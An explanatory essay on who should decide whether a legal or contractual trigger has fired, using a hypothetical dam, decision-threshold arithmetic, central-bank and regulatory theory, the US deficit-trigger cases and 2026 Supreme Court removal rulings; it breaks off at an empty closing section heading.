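# The costs and failure modes of letting independent bodies decide whether a governance trigger has fired

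## What it means to decide that a trigger has fired

Many laws, permits and contracts require a named party to take a stated action if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Someone then has to find, officially, whether the condition has been met. This finding is a determination, and whoever makes it is the decider. The usual advice is to give the decision to an independent body rather than to anyone the action would burden. An independent body is a decider that neither the regulated party nor serving politicians can direct, dismiss or deprive of funds because of what it finds. This advice has drawbacks that are hard to see without first separating the steps involved in deciding.

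In a hypothetical example, a private company owns a dam above a small town and makes its money by selling electricity and irrigation water. The permit's only sentence about danger requires the owner to lower the reservoir if the wall is failing.

### Four jobs in one sentence

Someone has to write the trigger, and here a state licensing office chose both the words "the wall is failing" and the duty that follows from them. Someone has to take measurements, in this case a technician who reads the seepage gauges, surveys the crest for movement and occasionally sends down a diver. Someone has to decide whether those measurements show that the wall is failing. If they do, someone has to act, in this case the owner, who loses water and income by doing so.

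One party may do all four jobs, or each may go to a different party, so it is possible to make the wrong job independent. For example, a public agency could own every gauge on a dam and still not decide whether the trigger has fired, if the dam's owner has the final say on what the readings mean.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court had to distinguish writing a trigger from determining that it had fired. Congress had exempted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides from import duties, but required the President to suspend the exemption for any country exporting those goods that he found to impose "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products. The challengers argued that this gave him the power to make law. The majority answered that Congress had made the law itself, including the duties that would apply during a suspension, and that the President only determined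 whether the condition had been met. Once he found that it had, he had to suspend the exemption and could choose only how long the suspension lasted. The majority also explained that legislators leave such determinations to others because a sensible law may depend on facts they cannot know when they pass it.

At real dams, the owner does most of the jobs. Under the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013), the owner draws up the emergency plan in coordination with the authorities. The owner also detects an incident, assigns it to one of four levels, from "high flow" to "imminent failure", notifies the authorities and tries to save the dam. Local officials decide separately whether to declare a public emergency and evacuate people. Self-determination means that the party that must act also decides whether the trigger has fired. This is useful at a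 dam because the operator on site may be the only person with time to raise the alarm when the dam is failing.

### Who might decide, and of whom they are independent

For the hypothetical dam, the licensing office could choose among several parties to decide whether the trigger has fired. The operator could decide, or it could hire an engineering firm, which would bring an outside view but would also want its contract renewed. A panel of interested parties, made up of the operator, the farmers, the town and the utility that buys the power, could debate the question and decide. The state could set up a dam safety agency with its own engineers and fixed terms for its heads. Or the governor could make the finding, much as the President did with foreign tariffs.

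Anyone who calls one of these deciders independent needs to say whom it is independent of. Independence from the regulated party means that the company cannot reward or punish the decider for a finding. The rewards can be subtle. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) includes among its indicators how often people move between a regulator and the firms it regulates, and how often the two sides are in contact. Independence from politicians depends on who appoints the head of the agency and for how long, who can dismiss the head, and whether a minister can overturn a decision.

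Independence from whoever pays overlaps with the other two kinds but deserves separate attention, because a decision-maker whom nobody can dismiss may still run out of money. The company pays the hired engineer. The legislature may fund the agency, or the dam owners may fund it through fees. OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, treats the choice between fees and taxes as less important than how the budget is set, released and spent. A yearly budget gives politicians more chances to pressure a regulator than a multi-year budget does. The survey also found that some firms pressure ministers and members of parliament to change a regulator's decision, so an agency that is vulnerable to political pressure may also be vulnerable to pressure from the industry.

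| Decider for the dam | How the company could influence it | How politicians could influence it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | It is the company | By changing the permit | The company |
| A hired assessor | By hiring another firm next time | Rarely at all | The company |
| A panel of interested parties | Through its own seat | By choosing the members | The members or the state |
| An independent agency | Through jobs, contacts and control of information | Through appointments and the budget | The state, or fees on dam owners |
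| An elected official | Through lobbying and campaign support | The official is a politician | The state |

A statute can close some of these channels, but only on paper. Formal independence is what the statute guarantees, and actual independence is how free the body is in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compared the two for 16 European regulators, looking at freedom from elected politicians, and found a link too weak to distinguish from chance. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator came out freer in practice than on paper, and Sweden's came out less free. The sample is small and scoring actual independence takes some judgement, so the 5% figure is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that formal independence produces actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, point out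 that anyone who expects better results from independent agencies has to believe not only that it does, but also that actual independence changes decisions and that the changed decisions improve outcomes.

### False alarms, misses and the point at which to act

The decider at the dam can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding that the condition holds when it does not, and it leads the company to drain its reservoir behind a sound wall. A miss is a finding that the condition does not hold when it does, and it leaves a full reservoir behind a wall that is giving way. No decider can be sure of avoiding both errors, because it cannot see inside the dam and can at best estimate the probability that the condition holds.

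Let p be the probability that the wall is failing, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a miss, both in the same unit. If the company lowers the water, it has made a mistake only if the wall is sound, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C. If it leaves the water where it is, the expected cost of error is p × L. Lowering is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore

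p > C / (C + L).

Suppose C is $20 million and L is $100 million. The threshold is then 20/120, or 16.7%. The company should lower the reservoir once the chance that the wall is failing reaches about one in six, even though the wall is very probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank sensibly refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

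Each cost is the difference between what the wrong choice costs and what the right one would have cost. Suppose a collapse would do 120 million of damage and lowering the water costs 20 million whatever the state of the wall. L, the cost of a miss, is then 100 million rather than 120 million, because the right decision would have cost 20 million anyway.

Medical researchers worked out the same rule decades ago for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the dam formula. They concede that the rule never came into wide clinical use. They also allow for treatments that only partly work, which matters for dams too. If lowering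 the water would prevent only half of the expected damage, it would save 60 million at a cost of 20 million, so L would fall to 40 million and the threshold would double to one in three.

Medicine adds the option of finding out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds where the simple rule has one. The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and runs a test in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. At the dam, drilling a core from the wall makes sense when p is 15%, because the result could easily push the estimate across the line. At 70%, almost any result would leave the decision unchanged, and the drilling would use up time.

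All of this assumes a decider who counts the whole of C and the whole of L. Few do. If a decider feels a share a of the cost of a false alarm and a share b of the cost of a miss, its own arithmetic favours acting when

p > aC / (aC + bL).

When a and b are equal, the shares cancel, so a decider who feels a tenth of each cost still acts at 16.7%. Distance from the consequences therefore does not by itself bias the answer, though it may well reduce the effort that goes into estimating p. The threshold rises if the decider bears a larger share of the cost of false alarms than of misses, and falls in the opposite case. An owner who would lose the power sales but not the houses downstream has a higher threshold, while an agency that hears from flooded families but never from farmers with dry fields has a lower one.

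A decider can also depart from the formula for honest reasons. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harms of treatment to reflect what a patient minds most, and the threshold changes with the weight. Two engineers could agree that the chance of failure is 25% and still disagree about the reservoir because one cares more about a lost harvest, and more engineering will not settle that disagreement. Unless the permit gives a figure for the acceptable risk, the decider chooses it and so writes part of the trigger.

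### Meters and judgement

The choice of decider would matter much less if the permit required the owner to lower the water once seepage passed 500 gallons a minute. Two people who read the same meter get the same number, and an outsider can check it afterwards, so a decider's lopsided threshold would have little effect. It can have a large effect when the trigger is "the wall is failing", because the decider privately estimates the chance of failure, compares it with a threshold that may never have been written down, and announces only yes or no. Someone who takes the words in their everyday sense might wait until failure is more likely than not, which is three times the threshold that the costs imply.

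The sample table that FEMA offers to dam owners mixes numerical thresholds with conditions that someone has to observe. It classes seepage above a set flow rate as imminent failure and leaves a blank for each dam's own figure. Most of the other entries depend on observation, such as cloudy seepage, a rapidly growing sinkhole, or a slope that has visibly slipped. Instrument readings beyond their preset values count, on their own, only as a "non-failure" event that someone should investigate.

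A numerical trigger also moves some of the discretion to whoever produces the number. Banks issue a kind of bond that absorbs losses when the bank's capital falls too low, either by turning into shares or by reducing what the bank owes. Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova (2013), in *CoCos*, compare bonds with a mechanical trigger, a fixed ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, and bonds with a discretionary one, under which supervisors judge whether the bank is about to become insolvent. The accounting ratio depends on how often the bank calculates and publishes it and on how rigorous the bank's own risk models are, and it can fall far too late. If Citibank had issued such bonds before November 2008, even a high accounting trigger would not have fired before the government put in capital, because the bank's reported ratios stayed comfortably above the requirement while its shares were worth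 1% of its risk-weighted assets. A trigger tied to the share price would not rely on the accounts, but it would give speculators a reason to push the price down. Supervisors can step in when the ratio lags, but investors can't predict when that will happen unless supervisors explain beforehand when they would act.

People can disagree about whether a decision requires finding a fact or making a judgement. In *Field v. Clark*, Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller rejected the majority's reasoning on this point. They accepted laws of 1809 and 1810 under which the President declared whether Britain or France had changed its edicts, because they regarded this as ascertaining a defined event. But they considered whether a foreign tariff is "unequal and unreasonable" a matter of policy, and thought Congress had given away its own power by letting the President decide it. The distinction is less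 clear than they suggested, because the President also had to use judgement under the older laws to find that the edicts no longer violated American neutral commerce.

Advocates of letting an outside body decide argue that the operator bears an unequal share of the costs. Critics reply that outsiders do too, that nobody elected them, and that industry or government can influence or ignore them. Others would leave the decision with the operator but require it to publish its evidence and reasons.

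## The case for an outside decider

An operator can be perfectly honest about a dam and still act far too late. Suppose the owner bears the whole $20 million cost of a false alarm, because the lost water and power sales are its own, but only a tenth of the $100 million cost of a miss, because most of the damage falls on the town. Its threshold for lowering the reservoir becomes

20 / (20 + 10) = 66.7%,

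against 16.7% for someone who counts both costs in full.

Suppose the owner's engineers put the chance of failure at 60%, and the owner believes them. If the owner lowers the water, its expected cost of error is 0.4 × 20, or 8 million. If it waits, its expected cost is 0.6 × 10, or 6 million, so it waits. For everyone combined, the expected cost is 60 million for waiting and still 8 million for lowering the water. If the chance of failure is rising by ten percentage points a month, the owner lowers the water five months later than would be best for everyone. Nobody has falsified a reading, and because the permit refers only to a wall that "is failing", the owner can sincerely think the wall has not reached that point.

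The state could try to correct the threshold with fines or liability, which raise the owner's share of the cost of a miss. But the owner would have to bear the full 100 million to bring the threshold back to 16.7%, and many companies do not have that much to lose. Letting someone whose income does not depend on the water decide avoids this limit, because the threshold is 16.7% whenever the decider bears the same share of both costs, even if that share is small.

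### Promises made in calm conditions

A government may not be a safe choice of decider, even though it has to think of the town as well as the company. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a government that pursues only the public good, and understands the effects of its actions, can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding itself in advance.

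"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the best thing to do, so they build, and the government puts up the levees. This is called time inconsistency. The best plan at the outset stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, and people who foresee this don't believe the plan.

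The formal version has two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the welfare of society. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as fixed. In fact x₁ depended partly on what people expected π₂ to be, and a government planning from the start would add this term to its calculation:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

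The first bracket measures how much the expected policy changes what people do beforehand. The second measures how much that earlier behaviour matters to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do later. Deciding afresh gives the best result only if one of the brackets is zero. The argument therefore doesn't apply where nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation.

Dam owners anticipate how the licensing office will decide. An owner might have a choice between spending 5 million on drains that keep the chance of failure near zero and skipping the work, which lets the chance rise to 15%. A well-meaning office that weighs the costs on the day will leave the reservoir full at 15%, because that is below the break-even point of 16.7%. An owner that bears little of the damage from a collapse foresees this and saves its 5 million. Had the permit fixed the trigger at 10%,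 and had the owner been sure that someone would enforce it, neglect would have cost it 20 million in lost water, so it would have paid for the drains. Committing to the stricter trigger in advance is better for the town, even though the office would have good reason to waive it once the risk had risen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this result was surprising because the problem arises without a greedy ruler or citizens who want different things, either of which would easily explain complaints about government.

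Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules rather than an independent body, because everyone could see when a policymaker departed from a simple rule. They also wanted a slow procedure for changing the rules, such as a two-year delay before any new one took effect. A written trigger is a rule of this kind. But if applying it requires judgement, its maker can escape it under pressure, without rewriting it, by deciding that the condition has not been met, so others have little reason to rely on it.

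### Appointing someone who cares more

In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government is tempted to create that surprise, but people expect it to try, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. The economist Kenneth Rogoff's remedy was to change who decides. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation.

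A small invented example shows what such an appointment buys and what it costs. The natural rate of unemployment is 6%, society would like 4%, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The decider tries to minimise

w × (inflation)² + (unemployment − 4)²,

where w is the weight it gives to inflation. It pushes inflation up until w × inflation equals the remaining gap in unemployment. Once people expect this, unemployment stays at 6%, the gap is 2 points, and inflation settles at 2/w percent. A banker who shares society's weight of 1 therefore produces 2% inflation for nothing, and a banker with a weight of 4 produces only 0.5%. But when an unforeseen shock raises unemployment, a fraction w/(w + 1) of it remains after the banker has responded, which is half for the first banker and four fifths for the second. This is the reason why Rogoff's ideal banker puts a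 large weight on inflation, but not an unlimited one.

A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, offers a way to avoid part of that drawback. If unemployment does not persist from one period to the next, society can keep a banker with ordinary priorities and set the inflation target below the rate it wants by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example, a target of −2% brings average inflation to zero and still lets the banker absorb half of each shock. Careful drafting of a trigger can therefore sometimes make a decider with unusual priorities unnecessary. The banker in this scheme still has to control interest rates without interference.

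In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) describes a basic trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Other economists proposed escape clauses, which release a central bank from its rule after a shock above a stated size. Rogoff thinks the failure to use one quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer. An escape clause is a trigger, so someone has to decide whether it has fired.

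### From central banks to regulators

*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, applies this reasoning to regulation. It argues that because elected governments hold power for a limited time, they have little reason to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next election, and they cannot bind the majority that follows them. Water and power companies are especially exposed because their pipes and plants have no other use. Once a company has built them, politicians can win votes by forcing prices below its long-run costs. A company that expects this invests too little or not at all. Some economic historians argue that nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

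Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, compares agency heads to Rogoff's central banker. Governments usually choose agency heads for their expertise and their commitment to goals such as competition or a clean environment. Such people are likely to value the agency's goal more than the government or the average voter does, much as Rogoff's banker values low inflation. This reverses the usual advice to delegate to someone who shares your goals. Gilardi (2007) adds that delegation makes a promise more credible only if the agent does not share the government's temptation to change course and the government cannot influence the agent's decisions.

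The pattern of independence in Europe partly fits this account. Gilardi and Maggetti report that statutes give utility regulators more independence than regulators of food, medicines or the environment, as one would expect if governments wanted to reassure investors. Regulators also have more formal independence in countries where promises are easier to break because fewer political actors can block a change of policy. But countries also copied one another, which helped spread the model to food and environmental regulation, where investors need less reassurance. These findings help explain why governments create independent agencies, but they do not show that the agencies keep the promises.

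Majone's utility regulator protects a company from politicians, whereas the town needs protection from the dam's owner. An agency that ministers cannot control may satisfy investors and still be too easily influenced by the owner. The argument about time inconsistency supports independence from politicians, and the argument about the operator's threshold supports independence from the regulated party, so the full case applies only to an agency that has both.

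### Who takes the trouble to learn

Ministries employ experts, just as independent agencies do, and Majone notes that politicians write very detailed tax laws with the help of advisers. Many people would defend an independent dam agency on the simpler ground that it employs experts, but they would have to explain why the same engineer would know more, or use that knowledge better, there than in a ministry.

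*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* summarises one explanation from Bawn (1995). When politicians decide how independent an agency will be, they also choose its procedures, which can restrict what it finds out. For example, an agency may have to consult a ministry's political leadership before it decides, or face limits on hiring outside consultants or short-term specialists. Greater independence can remove such restrictions.

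According to the same article, Gailmard and Patty (2007) add that officials will work to acquire expertise only if they care about the policy and have secure, long tenure. They call officials who care "zealots" and those who don't "slackers". Expertise takes effort to acquire and may be worth little outside the job, so an inspector who spends years learning how one kind of wall behaves loses the benefit of that work if a new governor replaces the staff. The article replies that a regulator's knowledge is less tied to the job than this assumes, because regulated firms will pay for it too. That gives officials a reason to learn, but also a reason to stay on good terms with a future employer.

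A zealous inspector creates a different risk, that of acting too soon. Suppose an inspector cares so much about preventing collapses that they count a false alarm at half its true cost. They will then order the reservoir lowered whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10/110, or 9.1%. At a 12% chance, that order is worse than waiting by 5.6 million in expected costs. The owner's decision to wait at 60% was worse than the right choice by 52 million. With these figures, it takes more than nine of the inspector's mistakes to do as much harm as one of the owner's, so which decider does more harm overall depends on how often each situation occurs.

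### People who cannot check the evidence

Residents below the dam cannot interpret seepage data, so they have to rely on what the decider announces. If the owner announces that the wall is not failing, residents who know the owner's threshold can conclude only that the chance of failure is below two thirds. If someone with the right threshold makes the same announcement, they can conclude that the chance is below one sixth. If every chance from zero to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, the average chance of failure after a reassuring announcement would be 33% in the first case and about 8% in the second. This also hurts a careful owner whose wall is sound, because that owner has no way to make its own assurance more credible.

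Governments face the same difficulty with one another. Majone imagines a treaty that requires heavy fines for polluters. If each country enforces the treaty alone, its regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and other countries will struggle to tell when this happens. He argues that giving powers to the European Commission made strict rules more believable, even though it had limited capacity to monitor.

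European drug approval shows the harm such distrust can do. Under a procedure introduced in 1975, a company with approval in one country could ask five others to recognise it. Those countries had 120 days to agree or object, and a joint committee then gave an opinion that an objecting country could ignore. A reform in 1983 reduced the number of countries to two, but national regulators went on objecting almost routinely. In 1993 the European Community created a central medicines agency, which Majone calls the great success of European regulation. National authorities still supplied the members of its scientific committees, but he argues that these members became more independent because they wanted an international reputation for good science, which they could not earn by doing their governments' bidding.

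Food safety went worse during the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. Europe had no body of food scientists whose judgement other countries trusted, and when the Commission lifted its ban on British beef exports, the French and German governments refused to comply. The co-chairman of Unilever, a large food company, called for a powerful independent European agency, partly to restore consumers' confidence. Majone judges these cases largely by whether traders and governments trusted the system, so they are better evidence that an outside decider can be believed than that it decides correctly.

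### What the outsider needs

An independent body with the right threshold is of little use without the operator's information. In a group of ten dams, one might have a 60% chance of failing and the others a 2% chance each. The owners know which is which, but none lowers the water because their threshold for acting is 66.7%. An outsider has a lower threshold of 16.7%, but if it knows only the average risk, it puts every dam at 7.8% and also leaves all ten reservoirs full. The outsider does better only if it can read the gauges or get truthful reports of them, and if its mistakes in reading them do less harm than the owners' delay.

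An outside decider also needs someone to act on its finding. The European food authority that the Commission proposed in 2000 would have assessed risks and published its conclusions but had no regulatory powers. When Rogoff first tried to publish his paper, referees objected that an independent central bank was only a veil that a government could remove whenever it liked. He thought it could still hinder a government enough to matter. How much it does so depends on the law behind it. Changing the status of the European Central Bank generally takes a treaty amendment and the consent of every member state, but a legislature that set up a dam agency by ordinary statute could abolish it by simple majority the week after an unwelcome finding.

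## The objection that nobody voted for the decider

People who want reliable findings worry that a simple majority can abolish a dam agency, but that power may comfort a farmer who has just lost a harvest because of one of the agency's findings. The farmer can vote against the governor but not against an engineer with a fixed term, even if her finding has cost the valley $20 million. If the farmer asks why she made it, she will answer that the wall was failing, as if she had read this off a gauge rather than made a judgment.

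The objection to an unelected engineer is stronger when the finding involves a value judgment, because engineers have no special authority to make one. Large losses alone do not make the engineer's position objectionable, since unelected judges impose them too.

### Values inside a factual question

Suppose a securities regulator may ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) if it finds a "threat to stability". Two members of its board agree that there is a 10% chance that the selling will bring down a sound bank. The first thinks missing a real threat would be 20 times as bad as a needless ban, and the second thinks it would be five times as bad. By the threshold rule for false alarms and misses, the first should act if the probability is above 1/21, or 4.8%, and the second if it is above 1/6, or 16.7%. So the first votes that there is a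 threat and the second votes against. Part of their disagreement may be about how much economic damage each error would do, which they could study, but the rest is about how much they mind each kind of error.

The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. Suppose farmers bear the whole cost of a false alarm at the dam, and the decider gives double weight to each dollar they lose because they are poorer than the townspeople. The threshold rises from 16.7% to 40/140, or 28.6%. If the chance of failure is 20%, the decider keeps the reservoir full under this weighting but would lower it if every dollar counted equally. Counting every dollar equally is also a value judgment. A phrase like "unacceptable risk" makes this hard to notice because it leaves out who accepts the risk and for whose benefit.

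A legislature can remove much of this discretion by writing a numerical threshold into the trigger. The United States tried this with the federal deficit in 1985, which led to a fight over who should produce the deficit figure.

### The deficit trigger of 1985

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, set annual deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, with a margin of $10 billion allowed in most years, automatic cuts had to close the gap. Half would come from defence and half from domestic programmes, with exemptions for Social Security and several programmes for the poor. Members of Congress could therefore vote for a balanced budget without voting for any particular cut.

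Forecasting a deficit takes judgement about growth, interest rates and how quickly departments will spend. The Office of Management and Budget, which works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, made separate forecasts. They also calculated the cuts programme by programme and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office. The Comptroller General reviewed their work and settled the final figures. The President then had to order exactly those cuts unless Congress first found the savings another way.

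The Comptroller General had strong legal protection against removal. He served a single 15-year term, and apart from impeachment, Congress could remove him only by a joint resolution and only for listed causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. Congress had never removed anyone from the post. The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued, as did a union whose retired members had lost a pension increase. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (July 1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the Comptroller General could not have this role. The majority reasoned that he was executing the law, because he had to interpret the Act and judge the facts, and the President had to obey the result. Congress could not keep the power to remove an officer who executes the law, except by impeachment. Justice White argued in dissent that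 this power was too limited to make the Comptroller General subservient to Congress, since removing him by joint resolution required either the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Comptroller General lost his role because he answered to Congress rather than the President, not because he answered to nobody. The ruling left in place a fallback procedure that required Congress to vote for the cuts itself, and Congress voted to confirm those already made. In September 1987 Congress passed a law that restored the automatic trigger and gave the determination to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the President can dismiss at any time. The law also raised the deficit targets and postponed the balanced-budget deadline to 1993.

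| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.6 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221.0 |

The budget office now had to make a finding that would force cuts on its own President, which gave it a reason to forecast strong growth and low interest rates. Its forecasts did tend to be optimistic. Congress had little reason to complain, because a low deficit forecast spared its programmes as well. The cuts depended only on a forecast made in the autumn, so a deficit that grew later in the year had no consequence. Politicians also used accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday into a different fiscal year.

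In October 1989 the office forecast a deficit of about $116 billion for the fiscal year that had just begun, which led to about $16 billion of cuts that Congress later softened. The actual deficit was $221 billion. Optimism explains part of the difference, but a recession and the rescue of failed savings banks explain much of it. By the following summer the forecasts implied cuts of roughly $100 billion, which neither party would accept. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced the fixed deficit targets with rules on what Congress enacts, which Congress can control much better than the economy. The act limited annual spending and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts and benefits.

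This history shows that putting an elected President's own staff in charge does not always make responsibility clear. The White House and Congress could both blame the economy for a target they had missed, and both gained from a forecast that hid the problem. Whether the Comptroller General would have made better forecasts is unknown, because he made only one determination, and the Act capped the cuts in that first year.

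### A President who can dismiss everyone

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court went much further than it had in *Bowsher*. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by 6 to 3 that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal by the President. Since 1914 the law had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection on the ground that the FTC exercised no executive power.

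Writing for the majority, Chief Justice Roberts starts from the fact that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the President. The President needs help to carry out the laws, and voters can hold the President responsible for what the helpers do, he argues, only if the President can remove them. Roberts quotes James Madison, who in 1789 described a chain in which the lowest officials depend on higher ones, the higher ones on the President, and the President on the community. When several people share executive power, each can shift blame to the others, but with a single President people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". The majority adds that protecting an agency from the President doesn't make it answer to the public, because Congress gains influence over it instead. It cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and joined the dissent.

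In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor accepts that responsibility to voters matters, but argues that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance these aims. Presidents could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss members who neglected their duties, and the agency's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She also points out that the other safeguards depend on the protection the Court removed. A rule that both parties must have seats on a commission does little if the President can dismiss everyone from the other party.

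Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Agencies write rules, enforce the law and judge disputes, and all of these powers now come together under the President. A company that is out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but several could now act against it together. To take the powers back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

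The majority's legal argument doesn't depend on whether presidential control leads to better decisions. As an account of how voters control officials, it works best for a few highly visible decisions. The FTC administers some 80 statutes by the Supreme Court's own count, and a voter gets one vote every four years on everything the President does. Residents of a valley who are angry about a reservoir have almost no chance of expressing that anger through a presidential election.

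### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by 5 to 4. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud that predated her appointment and that she denies. The Court refused to let the dismissal take effect while her lawsuit continued, because she had not received proper notice or a chance to respond. It also held that her protection from dismissal was constitutional. A valid cause must suggest that a governor is unfit for the office, and a President's wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the President can try again with a proper procedure, and that the courts have not yet decided whether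 the allegation is sufficient cause.

The Court based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, operated largely outside presidential control. The Court also described an early victory for the democratic objection, President Andrew Jackson's 1832 veto of an extension of the Second Bank's charter. Jackson argued that the bank made the rich richer at the expense of farmers, mechanics and labourers, and he easily won re-election. The country then went about 80 years without a central bank and suffered five major financial panics, which the Court blamed in large part on Jackson's campaign.

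So the majority accepts the argument about resisting short-term temptation for interest rates but not for trade regulation. Sotomayor asks why the principle should stop at monetary policy. The Court answers that early Congresses made banks independent but not officials who enforced the law. That may be good constitutional history, but it doesn't show that nuclear safety needs less protection from politics than interest rates do.

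*Slaughter* mentions other possible exceptions. It does not decide whether Congress may protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and it distinguishes offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature", which may not be executive at all. A body that decides whether a trigger has fired might therefore still be allowed to be independent if it publishes its finding but cannot force anyone to act on it. The boundary is uncertain, though. Sotomayor includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies that the President is now likely to control.

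Her list also includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already fired the safety commission's Democratic members. The ruling mainly strengthened the legal basis for those firings. According to the same article, nothing now stops a President from leaving such seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC. DLA Piper reports that the day after the ruling, the Court declined to hear an appeal from a former member of the board that protects civil servants from unfair treatment.

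Law firms expect more disputes. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts larger swings in policy from one President to the next, and Paul, Weiss points out that the Court didn't say whether earlier decisions by these agencies remain valid. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says the ruling makes it possible to argue that the President may also remove lower-ranking officers and civil servants. This may be the most important question for technical findings, because at a safety agency these are often the people who inspect the wall and estimate the chance that it will fail.

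### Europe's limits on discretion

European law limits what an unelected decider may decide. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private-law bodies run a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged what they had charged it, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. Under the ruling, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise and that courts can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy. Delegating such discretion would replace the institution's choices with the delegate's, causing "an actual transfer of responsibility".

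In 2012 the European Union gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the power to restrict short selling in an emergency. Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul this power, arguing that finding a threat and choosing a response required the kind of discretion that *Meroni* prohibits. The Court rejected the challenge in January 2014 because the law attaches conditions to the power. ESMA can act only if it finds a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or the stability of the financial system, the threat has cross-border effects, and national regulators have failed to deal with it adequately. ESMA must also consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, and consider whether its measure would make shares harder to trade. The measure expires after three months at most unless ESMA renews it.

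These conditions limit when ESMA can act and for how long, but they don't specify how likely a collapse must be or how many needless bans are acceptable to prevent one. The two board members who disagreed about a 10% chance could both follow every condition and still vote differently. ESMA has used the power cautiously. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, it lowered the threshold at which investors had to report short positions from 0.2% to 0.1% of a company's shares, and it left bans to national regulators.

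Under *Slaughter*, an FTC commissioner can have wide discretion but serves only as long as the President allows. An ESMA official has more protection and a narrower task. Judges can check whether ESMA followed its conditions and gave adequate reasons, which helps a trader who thinks ESMA misread the market more than it helps one who accepts its forecast but thinks Europe is too cautious about bank failures.

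### Procedures, conditions and public reasons

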